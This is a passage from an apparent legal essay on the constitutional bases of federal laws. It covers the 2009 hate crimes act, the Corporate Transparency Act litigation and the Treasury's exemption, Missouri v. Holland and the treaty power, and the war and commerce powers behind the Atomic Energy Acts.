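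| Part of the act | Characteristics covered | Constitutional basis | What else the government must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 249(a)(1) | Race, color, religion, national origin | Thirteenth Amendment | Nothing more |
| Section 249(a)(2) | Religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, gender identity, disability | Commerce power | A link to commerce |
| Section 249(a)(3) | All of the above | Powers over federal territory and the high seas | The attack took place in an area of special federal jurisdiction |

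The divisions also protect the act from the problem in *Butts*, where the Court could not separate the valid uses of the 1875 law from the invalid ones. If a court struck down the commerce part of the 2009 act, the other parts would remain.

The hate crimes law's provision on race does not require state action or a connection to commerce because of *Jones v. Alfred H. Mayer Co.* (1968). A developer near St. Louis had refused to sell Joseph Lee Jones a house because he was Black. Jones sued under a section of the Civil Rights Act of 1866, and the Supreme Court held that it forbade private as well as official discrimination in property sales. The Court upheld the section under the Thirteenth Amendment, saying that Congress may rationally decide what the "badges and incidents" of slavery are and pass laws to abolish them. Justice Bradley's opinion in the *Civil Rights Cases* (1883) had reserved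 the decision about what counted as badges and incidents for the Court.

*Jones* gives Congress roughly as much freedom under the Thirteenth Amendment as *McClung* gave it under the Commerce Clause, and far more than *Boerne* allows under the Fourteenth. But it can protect only a limited range of people. Congress could connect racial violence to slavery, and it included religion and national origin on the theory that Americans in the 1860s regarded some religious and national groups as races. It did not try to make the same argument for gender, sexual orientation or disability.

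For those victims, the act relies on the Commerce Clause, and prosecutors can prove the link to commerce in several ways. The attacker or victim may have crossed a state line, or the attacker may have used a highway or telephone. The weapon may have come from another state, much as Breyer had predicted. The attack may have disrupted business or other economic activity the victim was engaged in at the time. A final clause covers attacks that affect interstate commerce in some other way.

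### A punch in an Amazon warehouse

On May 22, 2015, Curtis Tibbs was packing boxes at an Amazon warehouse in Chester, Virginia, when a coworker, James Hill, came up behind him and punched him repeatedly in the face. Hill told an investigator and a police officer that he had done it because Tibbs was gay. Virginia's hate crimes law did not cover sexual orientation, so the local prosecutor asked the federal government to take the case. Hill had used no weapon and crossed no state line. The government relied only on the clause about interrupting a victim's economic activity.

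The assault disrupted the warehouse's work only slightly. Tibbs missed the rest of his shift, and Amazon closed the area for 30 to 45 minutes to clean blood off the floor, but other workers took on the work. According to an expert witness, the warehouse shipped 99.9931 percent of its packages on time during that shift, against an average of 99.9939 percent for the month. A jury convicted Hill, but the trial judge acquitted him, concluding that Congress had no power over the assault.

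The Fourth Circuit restored the conviction by two votes to one. In the majority opinion, *United States of America v. James William Hill, III* (2019), Judge James Wynn reasoned that Congress can plainly regulate the packing of goods for sale in other states, and so can punish violence that interferes with it. He relied on a 2016 Supreme Court decision about a man who robbed drug dealers. The Court had held that because Congress could regulate the local marijuana trade, it could punish robbers who disrupted that trade, however little each one took. It therefore did not matter whether the assault had made Amazon less efficient. Wynn considered the combined effect of all assaults on people at work, much as the Court had once considered the combined effect of all farmers like Filburn.

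Hill argued that the earlier cases involved crimes against property, such as robbery and arson. Wynn saw no reason why Congress could protect a company's buildings but not its workers. He added that, as automation spread, Hill's rule would give Congress more power to protect machines than to protect people doing the same jobs.

Judge G. Steven Agee dissented. He thought the jurisdictional element was defective because this clause, unlike the others, lacked the word "interstate", so a jury could find that Hill had interrupted economic activity without finding any connection to another state. Agee also thought courts should consider the act Congress was punishing separately from the jurisdictional element. That act was a punch, which is no more economic than the violence in *Morrison*, so he would not have allowed the government to add its effects to those of other punches. He noted that the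 Supreme Court had expressly limited the 2016 decision to robberies of drug dealers.

Agee had the better reading of the 2016 case, and he was right that almost any job would satisfy the clause. But Wynn had a good reply about the result. Federal courts have upheld the revised school-zone gun law as applied to guns that once crossed a state line. If Tibbs had been packing a gun for shipment to another state, the customer who later carried it near a school could have faced federal charges. It would be strange if Congress could not also punish an attack on the worker packing it.

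Still, coverage under the clause depends on what the victim happened to be doing when attacked. Wynn acknowledged that it would not have applied if Hill had attacked Tibbs at a private home while Tibbs was doing nothing related to commerce. A similar clause in the 1994 law would probably not have helped Brzonkala, a student who was in a dormitory and not at work.

The Fourth Circuit declined to rehear the case. In a statement, Agee (2019) urged the Supreme Court to review it as soon as possible, calling the issues nationally important.

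### Later appeals

Defendants have more often challenged the part of the 2009 act that rests on the Thirteenth Amendment, and at least five federal appeals courts have upheld it. In a 2013 decision by Judge Tymkovich, the Tenth Circuit upheld it against a challenge by three men who had kidnapped a disabled Navajo man in New Mexico and branded a swastika on his arm. They had argued that Congress could not punish an attack that took place entirely within one state. The Fifth Circuit also upheld the law in *United States of America v. Charles Cannon* (Elrod, 2014), an appeal by three men whom a Texas jury had convicted of attacking Yondel Johnson.

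In Maine, Maurice Diggins and his nephew attacked two Black men on the same day in 2018 and broke their jaws. Judge Gelpí (2022) wrote at the start of the First Circuit's opinion that Diggins's appeal was based on an objection to the Supreme Court's expansive reading of the Thirteenth Amendment. Bloomberg Law's *White Supremacist Loses Appeal of Hate Crime Assault Convictions* (2022) reported that he lost too. The First Circuit could hardly have ruled otherwise while *Jones* stood, since only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions.

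In *United States v. Alo-Kaonohi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that the *Jones* test, not commerce cases such as *Lopez* and *Morrison*, governs this part of the act, so citing those cases does not help these defendants. The court also read the Thirteenth Amendment as letting Congress protect people of every race.

The Eleventh Circuit also applied the Thirteenth Amendment in 2025 to an older civil rights law, which forbids racial violence against people using public facilities. In *United States v. Jordan Leahy*, Judge Rosenbaum (2025) upheld the conviction of Leahy, who had used his car to terrorize a Black family on a Florida road. According to Courthouse News' *11th Circuit upholds law targeting racial violence on government property* (2025), she was certain that the amendment's framers saw racial interference with travel on public roads as a "central badge of slavery". Solicitor General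 Phillips had made a similar argument about free movement in 1882.

The Supreme Court could still change the rule. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear a defendant's case, and in June he asked the justices to overrule *Jones* and strike down the 2009 act's provision on racial violence. He wanted them to apply *Boerne*'s test to the Thirteenth Amendment as well as the Fourteenth, and to require evidence of current need. That would make it much harder for Congress to reach private discrimination through the one Reconstruction amendment that does not require state action.

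Defendants continue to use the limits from *Morrison* against other laws. A 1994 federal law forbids using force, threats or obstruction to interfere with worship. In August 2026, *Don Lemon's Motion to Dismiss the Superseding Indictment* (2026) argued in a Minnesota case that this law exceeds the commerce power and is invalid unless the court reads a state action requirement into it. If the court agreed, the law would no longer reach purely private conduct.

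### Justice Thomas and Title II

Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority in both *Lopez* and *Morrison* but wanted to limit the commerce power further. Thomas (1995), in *Justice Thomas in Lopez v. U.S*, argued that this power does not cover gun possession any more than it covers marriage, littering or cruelty to animals, whatever their effects on trade. When states ratified the Constitution, he wrote, "commerce" meant buying, selling and bartering, and transporting goods for those purposes, but not farming or manufacturing. Thomas (2000), in *United States v. Antonio J. Morrison et al*, called the substantial effects test "rootless and malleable" and urged the Court to replace it. No other justice joined either opinion.

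Thomas's view would threaten part of Title II, though he did not say in these opinions that it was invalid. Its coverage of hotels would probably be safest, since they sell rooms to people traveling between states and those sales are commerce in his sense. A similar argument could support covering a restaurant beside an interstate. Applying the law to Ollie's Barbecue would be much harder to defend, because it sold meals in Alabama to people who apparently lived there. The Court upheld that application by adding up the effects of many restaurants, a step Thomas rejects.

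The government might rely instead on the meat having crossed a state line, but Thomas also has doubts about that kind of link. In 2011 he wanted the Court to hear a case about a law that applied to body armor because the armor had once moved between states. He saw a conflict between *Lopez* and an older decision that had accepted the same link for guns. Section 201's test for restaurants uses a very similar link for food.

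How much of Title II would fall also depends on how far Thomas would take his own argument. In his 1995 concurrence, he called for a test closer to the clause's text and history "without totally rejecting our more recent Commerce Clause jurisprudence". He also acknowledged that precedent and people's reliance on it might keep the Court from starting over.

If the Court adopted his view, Congress could try to base a ban on racial discrimination in restaurants on the Thirteenth Amendment. Under *Jones*, it would need only a rational connection between the discrimination and slavery, and it would not matter whether a restaurant's meat came from another state. Harlan made roughly this argument in his 1883 dissent. The argument would fail if the Court overruled *Jones*, and even under *Jones* it would offer little to customers refused service for reasons unrelated to race.

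## The Corporate Transparency Act

Unlike the laws in *Lopez* and *Morrison*, which dealt with guns and violence, the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 dealt with companies. It mostly required them to tell the Treasury Department who owned them. Congress wanted the information to fight financial crime and protect national security. A federal judge in Alabama still struck the act down in March 2024, mainly because it covered companies whether or not they took part in interstate trade. An appeals court reversed his ruling in December 2025, but by then the Treasury had exempted every American company.

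### Who had to report

A shell company has few or no employees, customers or assets. Many serve lawful purposes, but they can also hide where money comes from. Before the act, people could generally form a company in the United States without disclosing its owners, according to the government's Supreme Court brief, *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, McArthur and colleagues, 2026). Congress found that criminals put shell companies inside one another, "much like Russian nesting 'Matryoshka' dolls", so that an investigator who obtained one company's ownership records found only another company. Congress linked this secrecy to money laundering, terrorist financing, drug trafficking and fraud. It also found that the government needed owners' names to protect national security and interstate commerce, and to meet international standards against money laundering.

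The act applied to any corporation, limited liability company or similar entity created by filing a document with a state office, and to foreign companies registered to do business in a state. It exempted 24 kinds of entity, according to *National Small Business United v. Yellen* (2024), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. These included banks, insurers, and companies with a physical office in the United States, more than 20 employees and more than $5 million in revenue. The act therefore applied mostly to small companies. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) estimated that it covered 32.6 million existing entities and would cover 5 million new ones each year.

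Each company had to give FinCEN the name, birth date, address and identity document number of each "beneficial owner", meaning anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the company or had substantial control over it. It also had to report any changes to this information. New companies also had to identify the person who filed the papers to create them. Anyone who willfully failed to report or reported false information faced a civil penalty of $500 a day, a fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison.

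### Home-grown marijuana and health insurance

Both sides relied on two Supreme Court decisions about people who were not trading with anyone.

In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), Californians grew and used marijuana for medical reasons, as state law allowed. Federal agents destroyed one patient's plants under the Controlled Substances Act. The patients accepted that Congress could pass the act but argued that it could not apply to marijuana grown and used within one state for medical purposes. The Court disagreed. It called growing marijuana "quintessentially economic" because it produced a commodity, even in small amounts, and it feared that an exception would leave a "gaping hole" in the national ban. Under *Raich*, Congress may regulate local activity as part of a wider scheme for a whole market if leaving that activity unregulated would undercut the scheme.

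In *NFIB v. Sebelius*, the 2012 health insurance case, the government argued that nearly everyone needs medical care eventually, so Congress could regulate in advance how people would pay for it. Chief Justice Roberts replied that Congress may not regulate people "from cradle to grave" just because they will predictably buy something. Congress may act on the expected effects of an economic activity, but only if somebody is already engaged in it.

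The government also argued that the wider scheme needed the mandate, because the same law required insurers to accept sick people, and without a mandate healthy people could wait until they fell ill to buy insurance. Justice Ginsburg agreed. Roberts did not. He reasoned that the Necessary and Proper Clause does not let Congress "draw within its regulatory scope those who otherwise would be outside of it", and he distinguished the marijuana growers, who were already producing a commodity, from the uninsured, who were doing nothing in the insurance market.

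A newly formed company falls somewhere between the two. Its founders chose to act, unlike the uninsured, but filing a form with a state office is not trade, and the company may never engage in any.

### The Alabama ruling on commerce

The National Small Business Association, which represents more than 65,000 businesses and entrepreneurs, challenged the act together with Isaac Winkles, a member who owned two small businesses. Judge Liles Burke ruled for them on March 1, 2024. He accepted that the act might be sensible but said that Congress sometimes passes "smart laws that violate the Constitution".

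The government had conceded that filing papers with a state does not by itself bring a company under the Commerce Clause, and that its power came from what companies do afterward. This concession shaped much of Burke's reasoning on commerce. He replied that the act did not require a company to do anything afterward. Many companies plainly use the channels of interstate commerce, but he did not think this let Congress regulate all of them. In a 1946 case about utility holding companies, the Supreme Court had approved federal rules only for companies that used those channels. Under *NFIB*, the government could not rely on what a company would probably do later.

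Burke thought *Raich* did not help the government either. The drug law regulated a national market, and the marijuana rule was one part of that law. The Corporate Transparency Act attached a duty only to forming a company, which he thought was closer to having a gun near a school. He also doubted that the wider fight against money laundering needed the Act, because a 2016 FinCEN rule already required banks to identify the beneficial owners of companies that opened accounts. He considered that information nearly identical to what the Act required.

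The comparison with the gun law is unconvincing. People form companies largely to do business, hold property or limit their liability for debts, and a student with a handgun is doing none of these. The bank rule did not make the act redundant either, since a shell company can buy American property with money from a foreign bank that the rule does not cover. But Burke had a good point about the class of companies. The laws upheld in *Darby* and *McClung* also applied to whole classes of businesses, but Congress defined those classes partly by their links to commerce, whereas it defined the class in this act by a state filing.

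### The missing words

The act's reporting provisions do not contain the word "commerce". Burke found this "mystifying", because Congress routinely includes a jurisdictional element in such laws. Federal wage law, for example, covers enterprises "engaged in commerce or in the production of goods for commerce". He thought Congress could have required the same reports from companies as soon as they engaged in commerce, or banned the use of interstate commerce to launder money. But he refused to add the missing limit, much as the Supreme Court in *Butts* had refused to rewrite the 1875 civil rights act.

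Such a limit would probably have done little to weaken the Act, because a company has to move money to launder it, and moving money usually affects interstate commerce in some way. The main drawback would have been harder enforcement. FinCEN could not have treated a missing report as a violation until it knew that the company had started doing business, and a secretive company could have claimed that it had not.

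### National security, foreign affairs and tax

The Constitution has no national security clause, so the government combined the federal powers over foreign affairs and security with the Necessary and Proper Clause. It argued that foreigners used American shell companies to harm the country, that the reports would help agencies stop them, and that judges must defer to Congress and the president on such questions.

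Burke agreed that judges should defer on foreign policy, but not on whether Congress had the power to legislate. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), the Supreme Court had said that the rule confining Congress to its enumerated powers applies categorically only to internal affairs. Burke considered forming a company an internal affair. The Constitutional Convention had rejected proposals to let the federal government charter companies, and Congress rejected twenty bills for federal incorporation between 1903 and 1914.

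Burke also relied on *Bond v. United States* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that a law implementing the international ban on chemical weapons did not cover a crime as local as a woman giving her husband's mistress minor chemical burns. Burke thought that if meeting international standards on money laundering were enough to justify a law, Congress could regulate almost anything by finding a standard to meet.

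Burke's arguments from *Bond* and from history are weak. *Bond* was about how to read an unclear statute, as he acknowledged, but Congress clearly meant this act to cover domestic companies. The history is about who charters companies, and he accepted that the act left this to the states. His best argument was about the act's breadth. Two sisters who own a bakery in Alabama had to report the same details as a foreign official hiding bribes in a Delaware company, although the bakery had nothing to do with foreign affairs.

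The government could answer that it cannot tell which companies have foreign owners until all of them report. This is a serious argument for collecting the names, but it has no obvious limit. The government could equally say that it must collect information from every household to find the few that are helping a foreign power.

The government's tax argument was weaker. It argued that owners' names help officials check whether people report their income, and that the act gave tax officials access to the database. Burke replied that this reasoning would let Congress demand any useful information from anyone, as long as it shared the answers with tax officials. The challengers had conceded that a database used only for collecting taxes might be valid. The government did not claim that the act's penalties were themselves taxes, though it had successfully made that claim about the health insurance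 payment.

### The Eleventh Circuit's answer

The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit reversed Burke's ruling on December 16, 2025. Writing for the court, Brasher (2025) described the act as a law that Congress had passed to prevent "anonymous business dealings". Burke had focused on what made a company subject to the act, which was a filing with a state, whereas Brasher focused on what the act stopped companies from doing, which was trading in secret.

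Seen that way, the act "facially regulates economic activity", according to the decision as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup* (2025). Applying the substantial effects test, the court held that Congress could rationally conclude that secret ownership through shell companies, taken together, substantially affected interstate commerce. The missing jurisdictional element therefore did not invalidate the act, which is consistent with *Raich* and *Wickard*, where Congress was also regulating economic activity.

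The court also described the companies as "active in the stream of commerce", though the act does not require them to be. Sullivan, Kruckenberg and Gaziano (2026), lawyers for challengers in a Texas case, told the Supreme Court that the act regulated more than 30 million domestic corporations "merely because they exist". That is a little overstated, because the act exempts older, inactive companies that hold no assets and have no foreign owners. Most companies it covered therefore probably did some business or held some property, though the government never had to prove it. Brasher's reading seems closer to the Supreme Court's cases on economic activity, but it depends on the view that Congress was regulating secrecy in business.

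The challengers also objected under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and would limit a reporting law whatever power Congress used to pass it. *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act* (Hardy, Granwell and Danch, 2025) reports that the court rejected this objection too. The court relied on *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court let the Treasury require banks to report large cash transactions. The Eleventh Circuit thought the new reports were no more detailed than the banks' reports.

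### Four orders in two months in Texas

In a separate case brought by the firearms retailer Texas Top Cop Shop and others, a federal judge in Texas blocked the act nationwide on December 3, 2024, less than a month before existing companies had to file. The government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, where a panel lifted the block on December 23, finding that the act was within the commerce power (Locke Lord, *5th Circuit Lifts Nationwide Preliminary Injunction Against Enforcement of CTA*, 2024). Three days later a different panel restored the block (Casady, *Whiplash*, 2024). The Supreme Court suspended the injunction in January 2025 at the government's request.

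None of these orders finally decided whether the act was valid. In August 2025 the Fifth Circuit put the appeal on hold while the Treasury finished new rules, according to *Federal Reporting Law Threatens 32 Million Small Business Owners' Privacy*, a page by the Center for Individual Rights, the legal group representing the challengers. In March 2026 a judge declined to restart another Texas challenge, brought by two small-business owners (Olivo 2026, *Small-Biz Owners Can't Unfreeze Corp. Transparency Act Case*).

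Both the Alabama and the Texas challengers asked the Supreme Court to take their cases. West Virginia and 24 other states supported the challengers in *Texas Top Cop Shop v. Blanche* (2026). MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the Court declined both petitions on October 5, 2026, the first day of its term. The refusals are not rulings on the merits. They leave the Eleventh Circuit's decision in place, but that decision binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia.

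### The Treasury exempts American companies

The act lets the Treasury secretary exempt "any entity or class of entities" if reporting would not serve the public interest and the reports would not be "highly useful" to national security, intelligence and law enforcement agencies in fighting financial crime. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security must agree. In March 2025, under the new Trump administration, the Treasury used this clause to exempt all domestic companies. It also excused foreign companies from naming American owners.

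The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced a final rule in August 2026 that made the exemption permanent, and said that FinCEN would delete the information Americans had already reported. FinCEN estimates that about 28,000 foreign companies will have to report in the first year, which is fewer than one for every thousand entities the act originally covered. Sauer and colleagues estimate a drop in annual reporting costs from roughly $9 billion to $22 million.

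On October 27, 2026, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Oregon, challenging FinCEN's statutory authority to create the exemption. They argue that FinCEN effectively rewrote the act by exempting nearly everyone Congress meant to cover, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026). They also want the court to stop the deletion. The exemption remains in force for now.

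The words "any entity or class of entities" favor the Treasury, but the second condition favors the states. Congress had found that these reports were needed for national security, so it is hard to see how nearly all of them could fail to be highly useful. If the states win, domestic companies may have to report again, and the constitutional challenges would probably resume.

The reversal also weakens the argument that courts should defer to the government on security. In the Alabama case, the government's lawyers told Burke that he "must defer to the political branches" on the need for the reports. About a year after his ruling, three cabinet departments decided that reports from domestic companies were not highly useful. Their decision could not change what the Constitution allows, but it suggests that courts should look for a firmer basis than the current administration's assessment of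 a threat.

### What a duty to report has to rest on

Congress has no general power to collect information. To require a report, it needs power over the subject of the report, even though reporting may be less of a burden than a ban. In *Electric Bond & Share Co. v. SEC* (1938), the Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules for utility holding companies because the information concerned activities "within the range of congressional power". Congress requires tax returns under the taxing power, financial disclosures by people in bankruptcy under the bankruptcy power, and securities disclosures under the commerce power. The same rule applies to disclosure duties meant to protect national security.

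Foreign affairs powers can support such duties for foreigners. In 1798 and again in 1940, Congress required foreigners in the United States to register, and in 1938 it required agents of foreign principals to disclose their activities. Sauer and colleagues argued that Congress may attach conditions when a foreign company registers to do business, just as it may when a foreign person enters the country. They defended the narrowed act partly on national security grounds, but said the Court did not need to decide whether Congress could require reports from domestic companies.

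For domestic companies, the government succeeded with its Commerce Clause argument. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the act on that basis, and a Fifth Circuit panel relied on it when it briefly allowed enforcement in December 2024. Even Burke would have accepted the same reporting requirement for companies already engaged in commerce. Most AI developers facing proposed transparency duties would easily meet that condition. Congress can require reports for national security reasons, as it enacted Title II to advance racial equality, and still base the duty on the company's business.

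## The migratory bird treaty and the Atomic Energy Act

Judge Burke worried that if meeting an international standard could justify the Corporate Transparency Act, Congress could regulate almost anything. Missouri made much the same argument a century earlier against a law protecting migratory birds, and lost. Lower courts had rejected an earlier law that relied on Congress's ordinary powers, so the United States made a treaty and Congress passed the new law to carry it out. Congress also needed a new constitutional basis for regulation when it let private companies into the nuclear industry in 1954, because until then the government had owned nearly everything it regulated.

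### A second law for the same birds

In March 1913 Congress limited the season for shooting migratory birds and the number each hunter could kill. Key states had been unable or unwilling to stop the indiscriminate killing, as Lofgren explains in *Missouri v. Holland*. Federal trial judges in two cases held the law invalid, reasoning that it exceeded the commerce power and that each state owned the wild game within its borders in trust for its people.

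In August 1916 the United States signed a treaty with Great Britain, which acted for Canada. The treaty noted that many birds migrated through both the United States and Canada, supplied food and ate harmful insects, and were in danger of extermination. It set closed hunting seasons, and each government promised to take or propose the measures needed to carry it out. In July 1918 Congress made it illegal to kill, capture or sell the birds except as the Secretary of Agriculture's regulations allowed. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden, Ray Holland, from enforcing the law.

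Missouri argued that a treaty could not give Congress a power that the Constitution had left to the states. Otherwise, it warned, the president and the Senate could use treaties to set the times of state elections or force a state to accept the sale of opium. The federal government replied that the Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so if the federal government could not promise Canada that it would protect the birds, nobody could. It also argued that the law was valid even without the treaty, under the commerce power and Congress's power over federal property.

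In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the government, with two justices dissenting. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the Constitution expressly grants a power to make treaties, and that the Necessary and Proper Clause lets Congress pass laws to carry out the government's powers. A law that carries out a valid treaty therefore has a constitutional basis, even if Congress could not have passed it without the treaty. Holmes did not have to decide whether the trial judges had been right about the 1913 law.

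Justice Holmes accepted that the treaty power has limits, but this treaty violated no express prohibition, and he refused to find an implied one in "some invisible radiation from the general terms of the Tenth Amendment". He also called Missouri's claim to own the birds "a slender reed", since they might have arrived only that day and be a thousand miles away in a week. He thought the national interest in saving them was very great, and that the United States could protect it only by acting with another country.

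The change of basis succeeded, and Congress again regulated the same hunters, this time under a different power. But the treaty required a willing foreign government and the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, whereas the commerce power Congress used in 1964 was already available. The law would presumably also lose this basis if the treaty ended.

Congress might not need the treaty today. According to a headnote to *Missouri v. Holland* that draws on Clement Vose's history of the case, a federal law like the 1913 law would now seem ordinary. That is probably right, though in 2001 the Supreme Court read the Clean Water Act narrowly to avoid deciding whether Congress could protect isolated ponds because migratory birds used them.

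### How far a treaty can go

Holmes did not specify the limits on the treaty power. The Supreme Court supplied one in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Clarice Covert, a civilian, had killed her husband, an Air Force sergeant, at a base in England. An agreement with Britain let American military courts try such cases, and a court-martial convicted her without a jury. The Court ruled for her. Justice Hugo Black, writing for four justices, said that no agreement with a foreign nation could free the government from the Constitution's restraints.

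Black saw no conflict with *Holland*, because the bird treaty had not violated any specific provision of the Constitution. Under *Reid*, a treaty cannot take away someone's right to a jury trial or free speech. But the decision does not help a state or defendant whose only objection is that Congress had no enumerated power to act without the treaty.

Carol Anne Bond, whose case Burke later cited, made that objection. After learning that her husband had made another woman pregnant, she repeatedly put a toxic chemical on the woman's mailbox, front doorknob and car door handles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*. Federal prosecutors charged her under the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty concerned with terrorists and rogue states. The Justice Department argued that the treaty power alone was enough to support the law, the New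 York Times reported.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014), Chief Justice Roberts avoided this question by holding that the law did not cover Bond's crime. According to the Court's summary, preventing chemical warfare does not require the federal government "to reach into the kitchen cupboard". Roberts thought Congress would have been clearer if it had meant to take over punishing ordinary local assaults.

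Justice Thomas would have limited treaties to matters of international intercourse, excluding purely domestic affairs. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the Necessary and Proper Clause lets Congress help the president make treaties, for example by paying for negotiators, but gives it no power to carry out a treaty already made. Dodge (2014), in *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, counted three votes for limits on the treaty power that courts could enforce and only two for Scalia's reading of the clause, so *Holland* remains law. But the count may be out of date, because three of the justices who joined Roberts have since left the Court.

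Under Thomas's view, the bird treaty would probably remain valid, since the birds regularly cross the border. Scalia's view would remove the basis on which Holmes upheld the 1918 act, so the government would have to return to its argument about commerce.

### Government ownership of the atom

The American nuclear industry began as a wartime government project. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission and gave it the bomb project's plants, weapons, patents and fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium). The act barred anyone else from owning a plant that produced this material, except for research facilities that could not make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission also became the owner of all fissionable material in the country and had to compensate any private owners.

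Raw uranium could still be private property, but once it had left the ground, nobody could transfer more than a trivial quantity without a license. The act also restricted information about weapons and about the production of fissionable material. Anyone who passed on such information with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

The Atomic Energy Act's opening declaration made "the common defense and security" its paramount objective and did not mention interstate commerce. When the act became law in August 1946, the fighting was over but the war had not legally ended, so Congress's war powers were an obvious basis for the act. The Supreme Court had already let Congress use those powers to control private industry after an armistice.

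### Whiskey and rent after the fighting stopped

On November 21, 1918, ten days after the armistice with Germany, President Woodrow Wilson approved a ban on selling distilled spirits for drinking. The ban was to start the following July and last until the troops had demobilized, and its stated purposes were to conserve manpower and make war production more efficient. A Kentucky distillery with whiskey in its warehouses sued in October 1919, arguing that the emergency had passed.

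The distillery lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries Co.* (1919). Justice Louis Brandeis agreed that Congress has no general police power, but said that when Congress uses a power it does have, it may do the same things a state could do. The war power also extends beyond victory in battle, letting Congress guard against an immediate renewal of the conflict and "remedy the evils which have arisen from its rise and progress".

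Brandeis was willing to assume that the law would become invalid once the emergency ended, but he wanted a clear case before a court declared the emergency over. The Senate had just refused to ratify the peace treaty, Wilson was still running the railroads, and American troops were in Siberia. Brandeis also held that the Fifth Amendment applies to the war power, but that the ban did not violate it, since owners had more than seven months to sell their stock and could still export it. A few weeks later, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld new prohibitions that Congress had enacted almost a year after the armistice, in *Jacob Ruppert v. Caffey* (1920).

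The Court went further after the Second World War. A federal law that took effect on July 1, 1947, continued wartime rent controls. The next day, a Cleveland landlord demanded increases of 40 and 60 percent. A trial judge ruled for the landlord, reasoning that the war power had ended when President Harry Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities in December 1946, and that in any case Congress had not claimed to be using it.

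The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision in *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* (1948). Justice Douglas wrote that the war had helped cause the housing shortage, because builders had lost materials to military projects and millions of veterans had come home at once. Congress could therefore deal with the shortage after the fighting stopped. The law did not mention the war power, but Douglas wrote that the constitutionality of action by Congress "does not depend on recitals of the power which it undertakes to ...".

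Bradley had been much stricter in 1883, when he declined to consider the commerce power for a law that did not invoke it.

Douglas admitted that the effects of a modern war can last for years, and that if Congress could address all of them under the war power, that power might "swallow up all other powers of Congress". He answered that this case concerned only a shortage that the war had made much worse, and that courts could still review how Congress used the power.

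Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wanted a stronger warning about the war power. In his opinion, reprinted in *Wood v. Miller* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013), he called it "the most dangerous one to free government in the whole catalogue of powers". He wrote that Congress tends to invoke it in haste, when patriotic feeling makes moderation unpopular, and that judges review it under the same pressures. He wanted courts to be especially careful when a law affects people's liberty, property or economy and is only indirectly connected to fighting the war. He also denied that the power lasts as long as a war's consequences do, since it would then be "as permanent as the war debts". He voted to uphold the rent controls because American armies were still abroad and there was no peace treaty.

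Jackson's limit is sensible, but it depends on knowing when a war is over. Gillman and his coauthors ask whether Congress could have used the war power during the Cold War or the war against terrorism, neither of which had a clear beginning or end. Other clauses let Congress maintain armies and weapons in peacetime, but it is harder to argue that they let it run a civilian industry just because that industry might someday matter in a war.

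### Licensing private reactors

By 1953 Congress was considering whether to let private companies build reactors. The congressional committee on atomic energy asked the American Bar Association for an opinion on whether the government could still set health and safety rules if it gave up its monopoly. Samuel Estep, a law professor at the University of Michigan, wrote a memorandum for the association and published a version of it.

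Estep (1954), in *Federal Control of Health and Safety Standards in Peacetime Private Atomic Energy*, identified five powers that Congress might use. One was the power to make rules for federal property. The first private reactors would probably need fuel from the Commission, which could sell or lease it on condition that the recipient followed its safety standards. The Supreme Court had upheld similar conditions. In 1840 it let the government set the terms for leasing federal lead mines, and a century later it let Congress forbid San Francisco to sell electricity from federal land through a private company.

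But a reactor also makes new fissionable material. Estep saw that if Congress let companies own this material and sell it to each other, the Court might hold that the property power no longer covered it. The Commission could require each buyer to impose the safety rules on the next one, under threat of heavy damages, or refuse further deliveries to companies that disobeyed. This would be an awkward way to regulate an industry, and it would work less well as companies found other suppliers.

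The commerce power also seemed to have a gap, because Estep expected the first plants to sell electricity within a single state. He said Congress could rely on several powers, and advised it to make careful findings of fact and write the rules in terms of those powers. He was optimistic about the courts, which had not struck down a federal law for lack of congressional power since 1936.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to operate reactors under federal licenses. Its findings, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*, refer to several powers. One finding calls atomic energy "vital to the common defense and security". Another states that processing and using nuclear materials "affect interstate and foreign commerce". A further finding covers plants whose customers are all in one state. According to this finding, the need for protection from accidents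 that could damage other states "places the operation of those facilities in interstate commerce".

The defense finding is the best support for the parts of the act that keep nuclear material and secrets from enemies, including the government's power to refuse a license on security grounds. It is weaker support for limits on how much radiation a power plant's workers may receive. The commerce findings support such limits because the plant is a business that buys fuel and sells electricity. Several findings also mention public health and safety, which is a purpose of the act but not one of Congress's enumerated powers.

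The finding about accidents is stronger than the argument in *Wickard* because one reactor accident alone could disrupt trade in several states. It also requires far fewer inferences than the argument about guns near schools, since radioactive material can drift across a state line.

In 1954 Congress still relied partly on the property power. Companies could own reactors, but the government kept title to the fissionable material, and one finding called this essential to the common defense. In August 1964 Congress allowed private ownership of the material as well. It repealed that finding, along with another about private use of federal property, and kept the findings on defense and commerce. Congress also specified that the 1964 law did not reduce the government's existing authority to regulate nuclear materials and plants.

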